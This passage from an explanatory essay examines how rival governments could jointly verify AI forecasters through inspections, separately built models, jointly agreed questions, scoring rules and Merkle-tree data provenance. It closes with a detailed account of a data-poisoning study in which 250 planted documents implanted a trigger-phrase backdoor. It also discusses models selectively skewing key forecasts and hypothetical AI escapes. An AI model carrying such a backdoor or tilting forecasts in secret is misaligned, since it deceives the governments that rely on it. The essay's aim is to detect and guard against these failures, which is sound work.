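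Inspections can be designed to limit what inspectors learn. Bucknall and colleagues gave the example of the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The country under observation could examine the aircraft first or supply its own. Similarly, A might let B run agreed searches over A's training data and take away only summary figures, such as the share of text from A's state media. B would learn something about the data's bias without getting a copy.

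Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has proposed much greater openness. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (July 2026), he discussed his team's Plan A, a verified deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. Under the plan, companies would publish their model designs, their training methods and what happens in their research data centres. The data centres that serve customers would stay private. Each country would regulate its own companies and could verify what the others were doing. His team thinks this is feasible because about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare.

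This would be a strong form of inspection, because researchers everywhere could look for slanted data or an extra round of training, and B would not have to rely on a visit arranged by A. But a ministry that asks a forecaster about a coming war is a customer, so its questions, its secret evidence and the run itself would be private. B could still suspect an altered run or false inputs.

Publication would also take away much of the leader's lead. Kokotajlo welcomes this because he wants other companies and countries to catch up, but the leading government may not. His team puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent. A trusted forecast would be most useful to A and B when they were deciding whether to make the deal, but they would have to make it before they had the openness.

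### Shulman's case for separate building

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Carl Shulman gave a reason to expect separately built forecasters to agree. His argument has four steps:

1. Training a model to predict accurately pushes it towards the same beliefs about the world, whoever trains it.
2. Researchers can read those beliefs out of the model, so they need not rely on what it says.
3. Each side can do the training and the reading for itself.
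4. If models from builders who distrust each other give the same answer, that is evidence that the answer is true.

Shulman compared this to science. Scientists of every religion agree on roughly when the dinosaurs lived, even though their religions have incompatible creation stories. Someone who knows no geology can take that agreement as a sign that the method works.

Shulman thought this would help most where an analysis contains a hundred small decisions. An analyst can slant each one slightly and reach a badly wrong answer, and no busy politician will check them all. If the politician's own experts can repeat the procedure and get the same answer, there is less need to check. He also hoped that models would give their owners unwelcome answers, as when Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, corrects conservatives. An answer unwelcome to A would likewise be good evidence for B. If A's own model put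 the chance of an escape at 20 per cent, B would have little reason to suspect that A had tampered with it.

The second step depends on reading a model's beliefs, and the techniques for doing so are not yet reliable. A and B could compare the models' stated forecasts instead, but these can differ from what the models' internal workings indicate.

### Whether models from different countries think alike

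Today's models lean in different political directions. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the official languages of the United Nations. In a new conversation, they gave each description back to the model that wrote it and asked how favourably its author seemed to view the person. US models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese, which were mostly more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

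The US government has reported a similar pattern. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. CAISI is part of one of the rival governments, and the US commerce secretary used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Chinese officials could distrust this test for the same reasons B distrusts A's forecast, but DeepSeek's weights are public, so they can run their own test.

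A model's political lean can also change with the language of the question. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, but with only 7 per cent in English. CEPA, a Washington think tank, described an audit in which DeepSeek's answers about the war in Ukraine were largely accurate in English and Ukrainian, while several of its Russian answers endorsed Kremlin talking points. A and B should therefore put every forecasting question to both models in both languages. A gap between the English and Chinese answers would be a warning sign, and either side could find it without seeing any weights.

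A model's national origin is a poorer guide to how it advises governments in a crisis. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) used 400 expert-written scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, swapping the countries to produce 66,473 questions. The Chinese model Qwen2 gave significantly more escalatory advice than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but so did two other American models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama tested.

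The researchers' think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), later tested DeepSeek too, and its *Hawkish AI?* places the model in the more escalatory group. National differences were clearer in a follow-up study on nuclear weapons. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* reports that DeepSeek and Qwen threatened nuclear use most often of the seven models, in about 20 per cent of cases.

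The most awkward result for Shulman's argument is that all eight models recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia, according to CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*. Comparing an American model with a Chinese one would not have revealed this tendency, because both shared it.

These studies measured opinions and advice, not forecasts. A model that readily advises Washington to use force might still estimate correctly how often Washington does so. Training on forecasts with known outcomes should also remove some of the lean, because a lean makes forecasts less accurate. Suppose a model gives each of a thousand border disputes a 30 per cent chance of turning violent, and 10 per cent of them do. One common penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting violence as 1 and peace as 0.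 The model's average penalty is 0.13, whereas forecasts of 10 per cent would have averaged 0.09. Training to reduce the penalty pushes the model towards 10 per cent, whether its developers work in Beijing or San Francisco.

But there have been too few nuclear crises to train a model on. On the questions that matter most to A and B, a model has to apply what it learned from more ordinary events, and it may have become neutral only about the subjects that came up often in training. The recorded outcomes can also be biased toward one country. If Chinese developers take their outcomes from Xinhua and American developers take theirs from Reuters, the two models may learn opposite answers about who fired first.

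A and B could test this by training a Chinese and an American model on the same few thousand questions with agreed outcomes, and asking both models about Taiwan before and after the training. If their forecasts were closer together afterward, that would support Shulman's first step.

### What agreement is worth

Separate building also requires that each side can make a good forecaster. CAISI estimated in 2026 that the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about eight months. That gap is probably small enough for most questions about wars or elections, but it matters more when the question is about A's newest AI system, because B's researchers have never had anything similar to study. Governments without a leading AI industry would have to borrow a model, most likely from one of the rivals.

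The two models may also be less independent than they look. CSIS recounts critics' claims that DeepSeek had "distilled" ChatGPT, meaning that it trained its own model on ChatGPT's answers. Even without distillation, developers in both countries train their models on much of the same public text.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. On one public leaderboard, 71 models each answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33 per cent. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, they chose the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

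Using models from different companies reduced shared errors only a little. On the second leaderboard, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs did, after the researchers allowed for other similarities. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Governments that plan to compare the best model from each country are therefore likely to miss some errors because the models share them.

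The comparison with random choice probably overstates the problem. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so when two people who had never met both answered wrongly, they would also pick the same answer more than a third of the time. Some of the official answers may be wrong too, in which case two good models would be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. And the questions tested knowledge, while forecasts of war may go wrong in other ways. Still, the pattern is strong enough that A and B shouldn't treat two models' forecasts as independent evidence.

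Suppose each model gives a verdict of "safe" or "dangerous" and is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever is true, and that officials initially think both equally likely. If one model's verdict is "safe", the odds that it is right are 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. Two independent models will both be right in 64 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.8) and both wrong in 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2). If both verdicts are "safe", the odds that they are right are therefore 16 to 1, a probability of 94 per cent.

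Now suppose that when one model is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time. Both are then wrong in 10 per cent of cases (0.2 × 0.5), exactly one is wrong in 20 per cent, and both are right in the remaining 70 per cent. When the models agree, the odds that they are right are 7 to 1, or about 88 per cent. The second model's agreement therefore raises the officials' confidence from 80 to 88 per cent, when they might have expected 94. If some common flaw makes every model wrong in one case out of ten, the odds cannot rise above 9 to 1 even when a hundred models agree.

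Agreement between separately built models can also help detect cheating, and errors the models share weaken this use less. For example, government A may want a low forecast and government B a high one. If both models give 12 per cent, neither government is likely to have moved its own number far, even if 12 per cent is wrong. Agreement is therefore better evidence that nobody tampered with the forecasts than that they are accurate. This still makes separate building very useful to rivals whose main worry is manipulation.

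Separate building works only if neither government can adjust its forecast after seeing the other's. Governments A and B can each write down their forecast with a long string of random characters, exchange hashes of the two texts, and only then reveal the texts. Without the random characters, B could hash every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which one matched A's hash.

### How climate scientists compare separate models

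Climate scientists have worked this way since the 1990s. In the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, research centres in the United States, China, Russia and many other countries run their own climate models through the same experiments and put the results in a public archive. In one experiment, each centre suddenly quadruples the carbon dioxide in its model and simulates at least the next 150 years. Scientists use the results to estimate how much the Earth would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled.

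In the project's sixth round, two models from an institute in Moscow gave just under 2°C, the lowest estimates of all. A model from the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado gave about 5°C. Nationality explains little of the spread, though an official might suspect the Moscow estimates because Russia sells oil and gas. One of NASA's models gave less than 3°C, and one from the Beijing Climate Center gave about 3°C. Because all the centres had run the same experiment, researchers could trace much of the disagreement to how the models handle clouds.

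A and B could run a similar experiment on their forecasting models by giving both the same file of evidence, adding one worrying test result and seeing how far each forecast moves. If A's forecast rises from 2 to 6 per cent and B's from 20 to 43 per cent, the odds have roughly tripled in both. The test result then has about the same effect on both models, and officials can concentrate on why the starting forecasts differ.

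Climate models also share errors. For decades, many of them have produced a second band of heavy tropical rain south of the equator in the Pacific, where the real band is much weaker. Averaging the models does not remove the error, and researchers can recognise it only because they have measurements of real rainfall. Some of the models also share components, since several Chinese centres adapted parts of American models. Forecasters of war and AI accidents have far fewer measurements to check their forecasts against, so A and B would have to look harder for shared errors, for instance by adding models trained on deliberately different data.

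### Matching the arrangement to the rivalry

Joint building suits governments on fairly good terms. They can save money by training one model, and they have less reason to fear sabotage. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish collaboration, in which governments work together on a common goal, from coordination, in which they agree on a goal and pursue it in parallel. The researchers give the American and British AI safety institutes, which have tested models together, as an example of collaboration. Separate building needs only coordination, so it can survive much worse relations.

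The United States and China talk regularly but restrict each other's access to technology, so separate building is the most realistic basis for them at present. They could also adopt a commitment suggested by CSIS to test any AI system that advises on military or crisis decisions for escalation bias and for bias for or against particular countries, without exchanging weights, source code or classified data. If relations worsened until officials stopped meeting, each side could still publish its forecasts and run any models the other had released publicly.

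If A is far ahead, which is the hard case Shulman described, B's own model may be too weak for a useful comparison. A may then accept, at most, an inspection of its model that is limited to agreed searches and lets inspectors take nothing away.

A and B will probably combine these approaches because some parts of a forecaster are much more secret than others. The wording of a question isn't secret, so they can write it together. Each can then forecast with its own model and keep the weights secret. Both can also run a third model with public weights on the same evidence, which gives them a forecast that each can reproduce exactly if they use the same software and settings. If A's model gives 2 per cent, B's gives 20 and the public model gives 15, A needs to explain why its forecast is so low, and B has a specific reason to ask for an inspection.

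## Setting the questions and proving accuracy

Governments A and B can write the questions together, but each has a reason to push for its own wording, and wording can change a forecast substantially even if no one alters a model.

### From a worry to a question

B worries that A's new AI system will get out of control. Nobody can score a forecast of that, because A and B could later disagree about whether it had happened. A usable question names an event, a closing date and a resolution rule for deciding whether the event occurred. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) followed this pattern in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, where they used software to write some 50,000 questions from news articles to train a forecasting model. They give the example of who will be confirmed as Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025, which is settled by an announcement from Ukraine's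 parliament.

Parliaments don't announce AI escapes, so the rule for settling a question about one has to be more detailed. A and B might agree on this question: "Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will a copy of A's system run for at least 24 hours on a computer that its developer has not authorised it to use?" Three engineers would decide the answer by the end of March 2028, using server logs and incident reports. A and B would each pick one engineer, and those two would pick the third.

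Suppose the true chance of a "yes" is 10 per cent. These invented figures show how small changes to the question give very different answers.

| Change to the question | Correct forecast | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | |
| Count only escapes that A's government confirms | 2% | A |
| Count only escapes that kill someone | 0.1% | A |
| Close after one month | 0.9% | A |
| Close after two years | 19% | B |
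| Close after five years | 41% | B |
| Count failed attempts, including those in laboratory tests | 60% | B |

The 2 per cent figure assumes that A would admit to one escape in five. The figures for longer periods assume the same risk every year, so the five-year figure is 1 − 0.9⁵. None of these forecasts is false, and A's 2 per cent and B's 20 per cent could come from the same honestly built model if A counted only the escapes it confirmed and B asked about the risk over two years.

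The rule also has to cover missing evidence. If missing logs count as a "no", A gains by deleting them. A and B could make "the logs are missing" a separate outcome and forecast its probability too.

The standing instructions given to a model can also change its forecast. Metaculus, a platform that runs forecasting contests, tells its AI forecasters that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, since the world usually changes slowly. That is sensible for most questions, but it would also lower the forecast probability of an unprecedented accident. A and B therefore need to agree on the instructions as well as the question.

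### Fixing the rules before anyone sees a forecast

A procedure for two governments that distrust each other could run as follows:

1. Each side proposes the same number of questions.
2. Each side may add variants of the other's questions, with a different date, threshold or source of evidence, but may not delete the originals.
3. Officials from each side separately apply the draft rules to a few dozen past and imaginary incidents. Wherever they reach different verdicts, they rewrite the rule.
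4. Both sides sign the final text, including the instructions to the model, and name one headline question each.
5. Only then do the models forecast, and the two sides publish the answers to every variant.

The two governments should set the questions before seeing any forecasts, because a government that had seen forecasts for ten wordings could insist on the one with the most convenient answer. Letting each side add variants of a question works better than giving it a veto, since A could use a veto to keep an awkward question off the list. B could still add fifty alarming variants and talk only about those, so each side should choose its headline question in advance.

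Variants of a question also allow a consistency check before the outcome is known. The chance of an escape that kills someone cannot exceed the chance of any escape, and the chances of "an escape" and "no escape" must add up to 100 per cent. Chandak and colleagues ran ten checks of this kind on questions reaching as far as 2028. Their forecasting training reduced violations by 15 per cent overall, but it made the model 46 per cent worse on one measure of whether the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100 per cent. If a model gives 10 per cent for an escape and 75 per cent for no escape, its forecast depends on the wording of the question, and neither side should quote it.

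### The Brier score and calibration

The squared penalty in the earlier example of border disputes, (forecast − outcome)², is called the Brier score. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. Suppose 6 of 20 events happen, and three forecasters had given these probabilities:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| X | 30% for all 20 events | 0.21 |
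| Y | 50% for ten events, of which 5 happen, and 10% for the other ten, of which 1 happens | 0.17 |
| Z | The same as Y, but 5 points lower each time | 0.1725 |

X and Y are both perfectly calibrated, because events happened exactly as often as each predicted. Y scores better because it separated the more likely events from the less likely ones. Z's tilt makes its score only 0.0025 (the square of 0.05) higher than Y's.

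Calibration alone is a poor test of a forecaster. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a papal election with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't indicate which cardinals are more likely to be elected.

The Brier score gives little weight to rare events, and this weakness matters more to A and B. In another example from Paleka and colleagues, half the questions are coin tosses and half concern events with a 5 per cent chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but can only guess at the coin tosses averages about 0.125. A forecaster who has no special insight into the rare events but does somewhat better than chance on the coin tosses averages about 0.10, and so looks better.

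Paleka and colleagues recommended also reporting a logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. If an escape occurs, forecasts of 2 per cent and 0.1 per cent get almost the same Brier penalty, 0.96 and 0.998, but the logarithmic penalty is much larger for the overconfident 0.1 per cent forecast, at 6.9 compared with 3.9.

### How accurate AI forecasters are in late 2026

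The best AI forecasters are now about as accurate as the best people on ordinary questions about politics, business and technology. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question in the latest Metaculus contest. Two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. The professionals led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. The best individual people still have a slight edge over the best AI systems, since people took the top four places when Metaculus ranked everyone individually.

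ForecastBench, the other main test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 several AI systems were statistically level with them, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the AI systems were being compared with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the institute lists the same problem among its caveats and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

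A more serious concern for A and B is how much of the AI systems' skill comes from other people's forecasts. Half the ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and entrants see the going price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed 527 entrants and found that 442 did significantly worse on these questions than the price they had been shown, and none did demonstrably better. ForecastBench's baseline models scored 68.1 out of 100 with the price and 51.5 without it. Always answering 50 per cent scores 50.

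The leading systems have search tools that those baseline models lack, so the leading systems would probably lose less. But there will be no market price for a question about A's secret test results. The Metaculus contests are better evidence for such questions, because Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the AI systems, at least in the spring.

Good forecasters have also done badly on AI itself. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) wrote that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous problems in mathematics, before the end of the year, and AI did so by November. If the same bias affects forecasts of AI accidents, a shared forecasting system would probably understate the danger from A's new system, which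 would benefit A even though nobody had tampered with the forecasts.

### What a model small enough to audit gives up

A smaller model is easier to search and cheaper to retrain. Chandak and colleagues published the model, code and forecasting questions for OpenForecaster-8B, which has about 8 billion weights. The final training run took about 1,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly five days on one machine with eight of them, so either government could afford to repeat it.

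On 302 questions about events between May and August 2025, the model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, which is fifteen times its size. On 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, it beat another much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, but did clearly worse than GPT-OSS-120B. Training on news questions evidently helped the model most on other news questions.

Nobody has directly measured how much accuracy A and B would lose by choosing such a model, but published scores allow a rough estimate. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) reports that the company's Foresight-v3, which runs on a single graphics processor, scored 67.7 on ForecastBench's index in July, against 69.3 for superforecasters. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so the Brier scores were about 0.104 and 0.094. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human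 Superforecasters*, leading models' Brier scores had been improving by about 0.015 a year. The gap of 0.01 is therefore about eight months of progress at that rate.

Lightning Rod was promoting its own product and does not state the model's size. OpenForecaster-8B is easier to inspect but probably further behind. When it came out in December 2025, its closest rivals included DeepSeek-R1, which was nearly a year old, and a year of progress improves scores by about 0.015. A reasonable guess is that an auditable model scores 0.01 to 0.02 worse.

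That loss is bigger than it sounds. A forecaster who misses the true probability by 10 points on every question loses 0.01, and one who misses by 14 points loses 0.02. Forecaster Z lost only 0.0025 from its 5-point tilt. A minister who cared only about accuracy should therefore prefer a strong model with a slight tilt to a small one that has not been tilted. In a negotiation, the small model may still be the better choice, provided its errors are as likely to hurt one side as the other.

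A government with a stronger private system may ignore the shared one. If the shared model puts the chance of an escape at 15 per cent and A's own model, which also uses A's secret test results, puts it at 4 per cent, A's ministers will plan around the lower figure. Forethought warns that if forecasts keep getting better with more computing power, the actors who can afford the best forecasts could use them to outmanoeuvre the rest. A could even use its private model to find questions on which the shared model errs in A's favour, and propose those. B's right to add variants would limit this but not prevent it.

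The shared forecast would still be useful to B because A would have to explain what evidence lowers the number from 15 to 4. B could ask to see that evidence, though A might falsify it.

### Leaks in tests on past events

Developers often test a forecaster on past events that happened after its training text ends, because they can score its forecasts immediately. Paleka and colleagues described several ways the answers leak into such tests.

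The choice of questions can give away the answer. Suppose a tester in 2025 uses only questions that are already settled, and asks a model to forecast, as if it were 2021, whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100. The answer must be "no", because a "yes" could not have been settled until 2026, when she would have turned 100. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published test set and at least 10 per cent in another.

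Search engines also leak later information into date-limited results. A search limited to the first nine months of 2024 returned a page, supposedly from January, about a Nobel Prize announced in October. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and allowed only pages from before 2020, the results were full of US politics, a connection few people would have made before the Capitol riot of 2021. Even if the pages are old, their ranking reflects what people later found important.

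A model's training data may also include information from after its official cutoff date. GPT-4o's cutoff was October 2023, but when Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November. They could not be sure this was a leak, because newspapers had discussed the visit in October and the model might have guessed the date.

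Small leaks matter because the differences between good forecasters are small. If a model scores 0.10 on questions whose answers haven't leaked and answers a leaked tenth of the test perfectly, its average improves to 0.09, which looks like eight months of progress. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that AI had caught up with superforecasters, describes a system that scored 0.108 on past questions against the superforecasters' 0.111. Perfect answers to 3 per cent of the questions would produce that lead. The system's developers had found leaks in 1.65 per cent of its search results.

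Chandak and colleagues reduced the problem by replacing live search with monthly snapshots of news sites and using only articles published at least a month before the answer was known. They also had to clean their questions, because more than 40 per cent of the selected questions contained the answer. A model trained on the uncleaned questions got worse at forecasting.

Rivals also face the risk that A leaks the answers on purpose by adding them to the training data. A and B can use past events to develop a system, but they should judge it on events that have not happened yet and exchange hashes of their forecasts beforehand.

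### How many questions it takes to catch a tilt

Suppose A's model always answers 25 per cent for events that really happen 30 per cent of the time. After 100 such questions B would expect about 30 events, give or take 5, so a count of 30 is no proof that 25 was wrong. The usual formula for the number of questions needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.3 × 0.7 / 0.05² ≈ 660

The 1.96 limits the chance of accusing an honest forecaster to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a biased one.

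A and B could collect 660 ordinary questions fairly quickly, since Metaculus scored 297 in its spring 2026 contest alone. But the formula assumes that the questions are independent, and a single war or election can settle dozens of them at once. If questions come in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, A and B need 2.8 times as many, or about 1,850.

Short records are almost useless for proving accuracy. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives the superforecasters an average Brier score of 0.086 over 16 races if the Democrat won in Alaska, where the count was unfinished, and 0.108 if she lost. The 0.022 difference from that one result is larger than a year's improvement in AI forecasters' scores.

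Rare dangers are much harder. To tell a yearly risk of 1 per cent from one of 3 per cent, with the same error rates, B needs

n = (1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.84 × √(0.03 × 0.97))² / 0.02² ≈ 290

question-years, where a question-year is one possible accident watched for one year. Over that time B would expect about three accidents if the risk is 1 per cent and nine if it is 3. A and B could watch one AI system for 290 years, or 29 similar systems for ten years. Neither is practical when developers replace their systems every few months.

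Mistakes in resolving the questions could also obscure the result. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1 to 5 per cent for one automated method. If judges get 2 per cent of the questions wrong in either direction, a true risk of 1 per cent produces "yes" verdicts about 3 per cent of the time, an error as large as the difference B was trying to detect.

Even a very long record would not reveal selective cheating. Suppose a model answers 997 questions honestly but, on the three that matter most to A, gives a probability of 2 per cent when the true chance is 20 per cent. Each false forecast adds 0.18², or about 0.03, to the expected penalty for that question, but the average over all 1,000 questions rises by only 0.0001. Luck alone typically moves such an average by about 0.006, sixty times as much. B would therefore have to look for this kind of cheating in the model's data, training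 and operation.

### Forecasts about choices

A and B want to know what would happen under different policies, such as launching now or waiting six months. This calls for conditional forecasts, which give a probability assuming that some condition holds. Only one of the two policies will be carried out, so half of these forecasts can never be scored. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI models on conditional questions in about 2025 and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Alexander also wrote that experts still rate the models below top superforecasters.

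A correct conditional forecast can mislead too. Suppose A will launch only if its final safety tests go well, and that they have an even chance of going well. The chance of an escape is 2 per cent if A launches after good results and 20 per cent if it launches after bad ones. The correct forecast for "If A launches, will the system escape?" is 2 per cent, because A launches only after good results. An official who concluded from this that launching is safe and skipped the tests would face a risk of 11 per cent.

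One remedy is to ask for a forecast under each combination of launch decision and test result. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human panel but manageable for an AI system. Alexander mentions a company that already does something similar, though nobody has studied how well the method works. The institute is trying to test it with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see the effect.

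### Forecasts that change the event

A trusted forecast may also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose the risk of an escape is 20 per cent if A launches now and 4 per cent if it waits, and A has promised to wait whenever the shared forecast is above 10 per cent. Any forecast above 10 makes A wait, so the risk is 4 per cent. With any lower forecast A launches, and the risk is 20 per cent. No single number can therefore be right. The system can instead publish two conditional forecasts, 20 per cent if A launches and 4 per cent if it waits, which are correct whatever A decides.

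Ordinary scoring penalises useful warnings. If B forecasts a 20 per cent chance of an escape, which persuades A to wait, and nothing escapes, B's Brier penalty is 0.04, while A's penalty for its complacent forecast of 2 per cent is only 0.0004. A and B should therefore score a forecast only if the policy it assumed was followed, which would leave B's forecast unscored if A changed its plans.

Forecasts of war carry the opposite danger, because they can make war more likely. Suppose that after a forecast of 10 per cent or less both armies stay in barracks and the chance of war is 3 per cent, while after a higher forecast both mobilise and the chance is 40 per cent. Forecasts of 3 per cent and 40 per cent would then both be accurate. The expected Brier penalty is 0.03 for the first and 0.24 for the second, so in this example the forecast with the better expected score is also the one that makes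 war less likely.

But if mobilising made war 99 per cent certain, a forecast of 99 per cent would have an expected penalty of only 0.01, and the forecast that starts the war would score better. Developers can avoid rewarding such forecasts by training the model only on questions whose outcomes its answers could not have influenced, such as those about past events or those where its forecasts stayed sealed until the outcome was known.

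## Establishing where the training data came from

A and B can agree on every word of a question and still get a biased forecast, because the model learned its base rates from text that somebody chose. Before they train or adopt a model, they need to agree on a checkable record of where each training file came from and what anyone did to it afterwards.

### Building a joint record

The procedure could have five steps:

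1. Each government nominates sources, such as newspapers, scientific journals, court records and accident databases.
2. Both governments approve the list, and the record notes who nominated what.
3. For every file, engineers record the source, the download date and a hash.
4. Software combines all the hashes into one fingerprint, which both governments sign and publish.
5. Engineers write every later step, such as deleting duplicates, as a program that either side can run again.

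The fingerprint comes from a Merkle tree, which the computer scientist Ralph Merkle invented in 1979. For four files the software calculates seven hashes, where H(…) means the hash of whatever is in the brackets:

- h1 = H(file 1), h2 = H(file 2), h3 = H(file 3), h4 = H(file 4)
- h12 = H(h1 followed by h2), h34 = H(h3 followed by h4)
- root = H(h12 followed by h34)

The governments publish only the root. If someone changes a comma in file 3, h3 changes, and so do h34 and the root. To prove that file 3 belongs to the collection, A gives B the file along with h4 and h12. B hashes the file to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, then combines h12 with h34 to get the root and compares it with the published one. B does not need to see the other three files. Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, so a proof for one file in a billion needs only about 30 hashes.

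This helps when A cannot hand over everything, for example because a newspaper has licensed its archive to A alone. B can pick 3,000 files at random and ask for each one with its proof. If one file in a thousand comes from an unapproved source, B has a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one. But if only 250 files in a billion are bad, B would have to draw about 12 million for the same chance. It is much safer if both sides hold the whole collection. A trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) take up about 4 terabytes, and an ordinary server can hash that in a few hours.

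A published root proves that the files existed by the day of publication, but not that an article marked 2019 dates from 2019. A backdated article could leak the answers to test questions. B can check a sample of dates against copies in independent web archives.

Filtering is fairly easy to verify. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) recommends using hashes to check steps that give the same output every time, such as cleaning text, and treating training separately because its output usually varies. B can run A's filters on the same raw files and compare hashes of the results. The record has to include the settings as well as the code. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that even a changed rule for retrying failed downloads can alter a dataset.

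Filters can also bias the data, so A and B should negotiate over them as carefully as over the sources. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss language model, removed the 5 per cent of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each of nine languages, according to Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*. Violence counted as a form of toxicity. Such a filter is reasonable for a chatbot, but it could remove many reports of massacres from the training data of a war forecaster. The developers also dropped websites that had opted out of AI use, which removed about 8 per cent of their English text. If independent newspapers opt out more often than state media do, this rule would unintentionally increase state media's share of the data.

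### What a matching fingerprint proves

If the roots match, A and B know that the files on record are the ones they agreed on. The match does not establish that the files are true, balanced or free of planted text, since a false article has just as valid a hash as a true one. It also does not establish that A trained its model on these files, which B can check only by repeating the training.

The joint record becomes more useful if someone later finds a problem with a data source, because it would let A and B identify every version of the forecaster trained on that source. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public dataset of five billion captioned images. The observatory recommended withdrawing the models trained on it, but nobody could list them all, as Cesarano and Monperrus recount.

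A and B can also test the data for balance by experiment. To choose their data, the Apertus developers continued training a small model, with 1.5 billion weights, on different mixtures in which the dataset being tested typically made up 30 per cent. A and B could test a disputed source in the same way, by training one small model with it and another without it, then giving both the same thousand forecasting questions. If the source consistently lowers the forecasts of accidents in A's laboratories, B has a specific objection to it. These questions would probably miss a backdoor, as would any set of ordinary questions.

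### How little planted text is enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) describes the largest data poisoning experiment up to that time. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added documents meant to create a backdoor that made each model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. One hundred such documents were too few, but 250 created the backdoor in models of every size, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

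The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. In a collection of a trillion tokens, that is

420,000 / 1,000,000,000,000 = 0.000042 per cent

or about one token in 2.4 million. It is like hiding three books in a library of seven million. The largest collection in the experiment had 260 billion tokens, so the figure for a trillion assumes that the pattern continues.

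Earlier experiments had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly and colleagues challenged this assumption, and their result means that a collection that is 99.99 per cent clean may not be clean enough for A and B. They taught models to produce gibberish and to switch from English to German, but nobody knows whether a subtler behaviour, such as lowering forecasts about one country's AI systems, would take more poisoned documents. They did not test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In one of their experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

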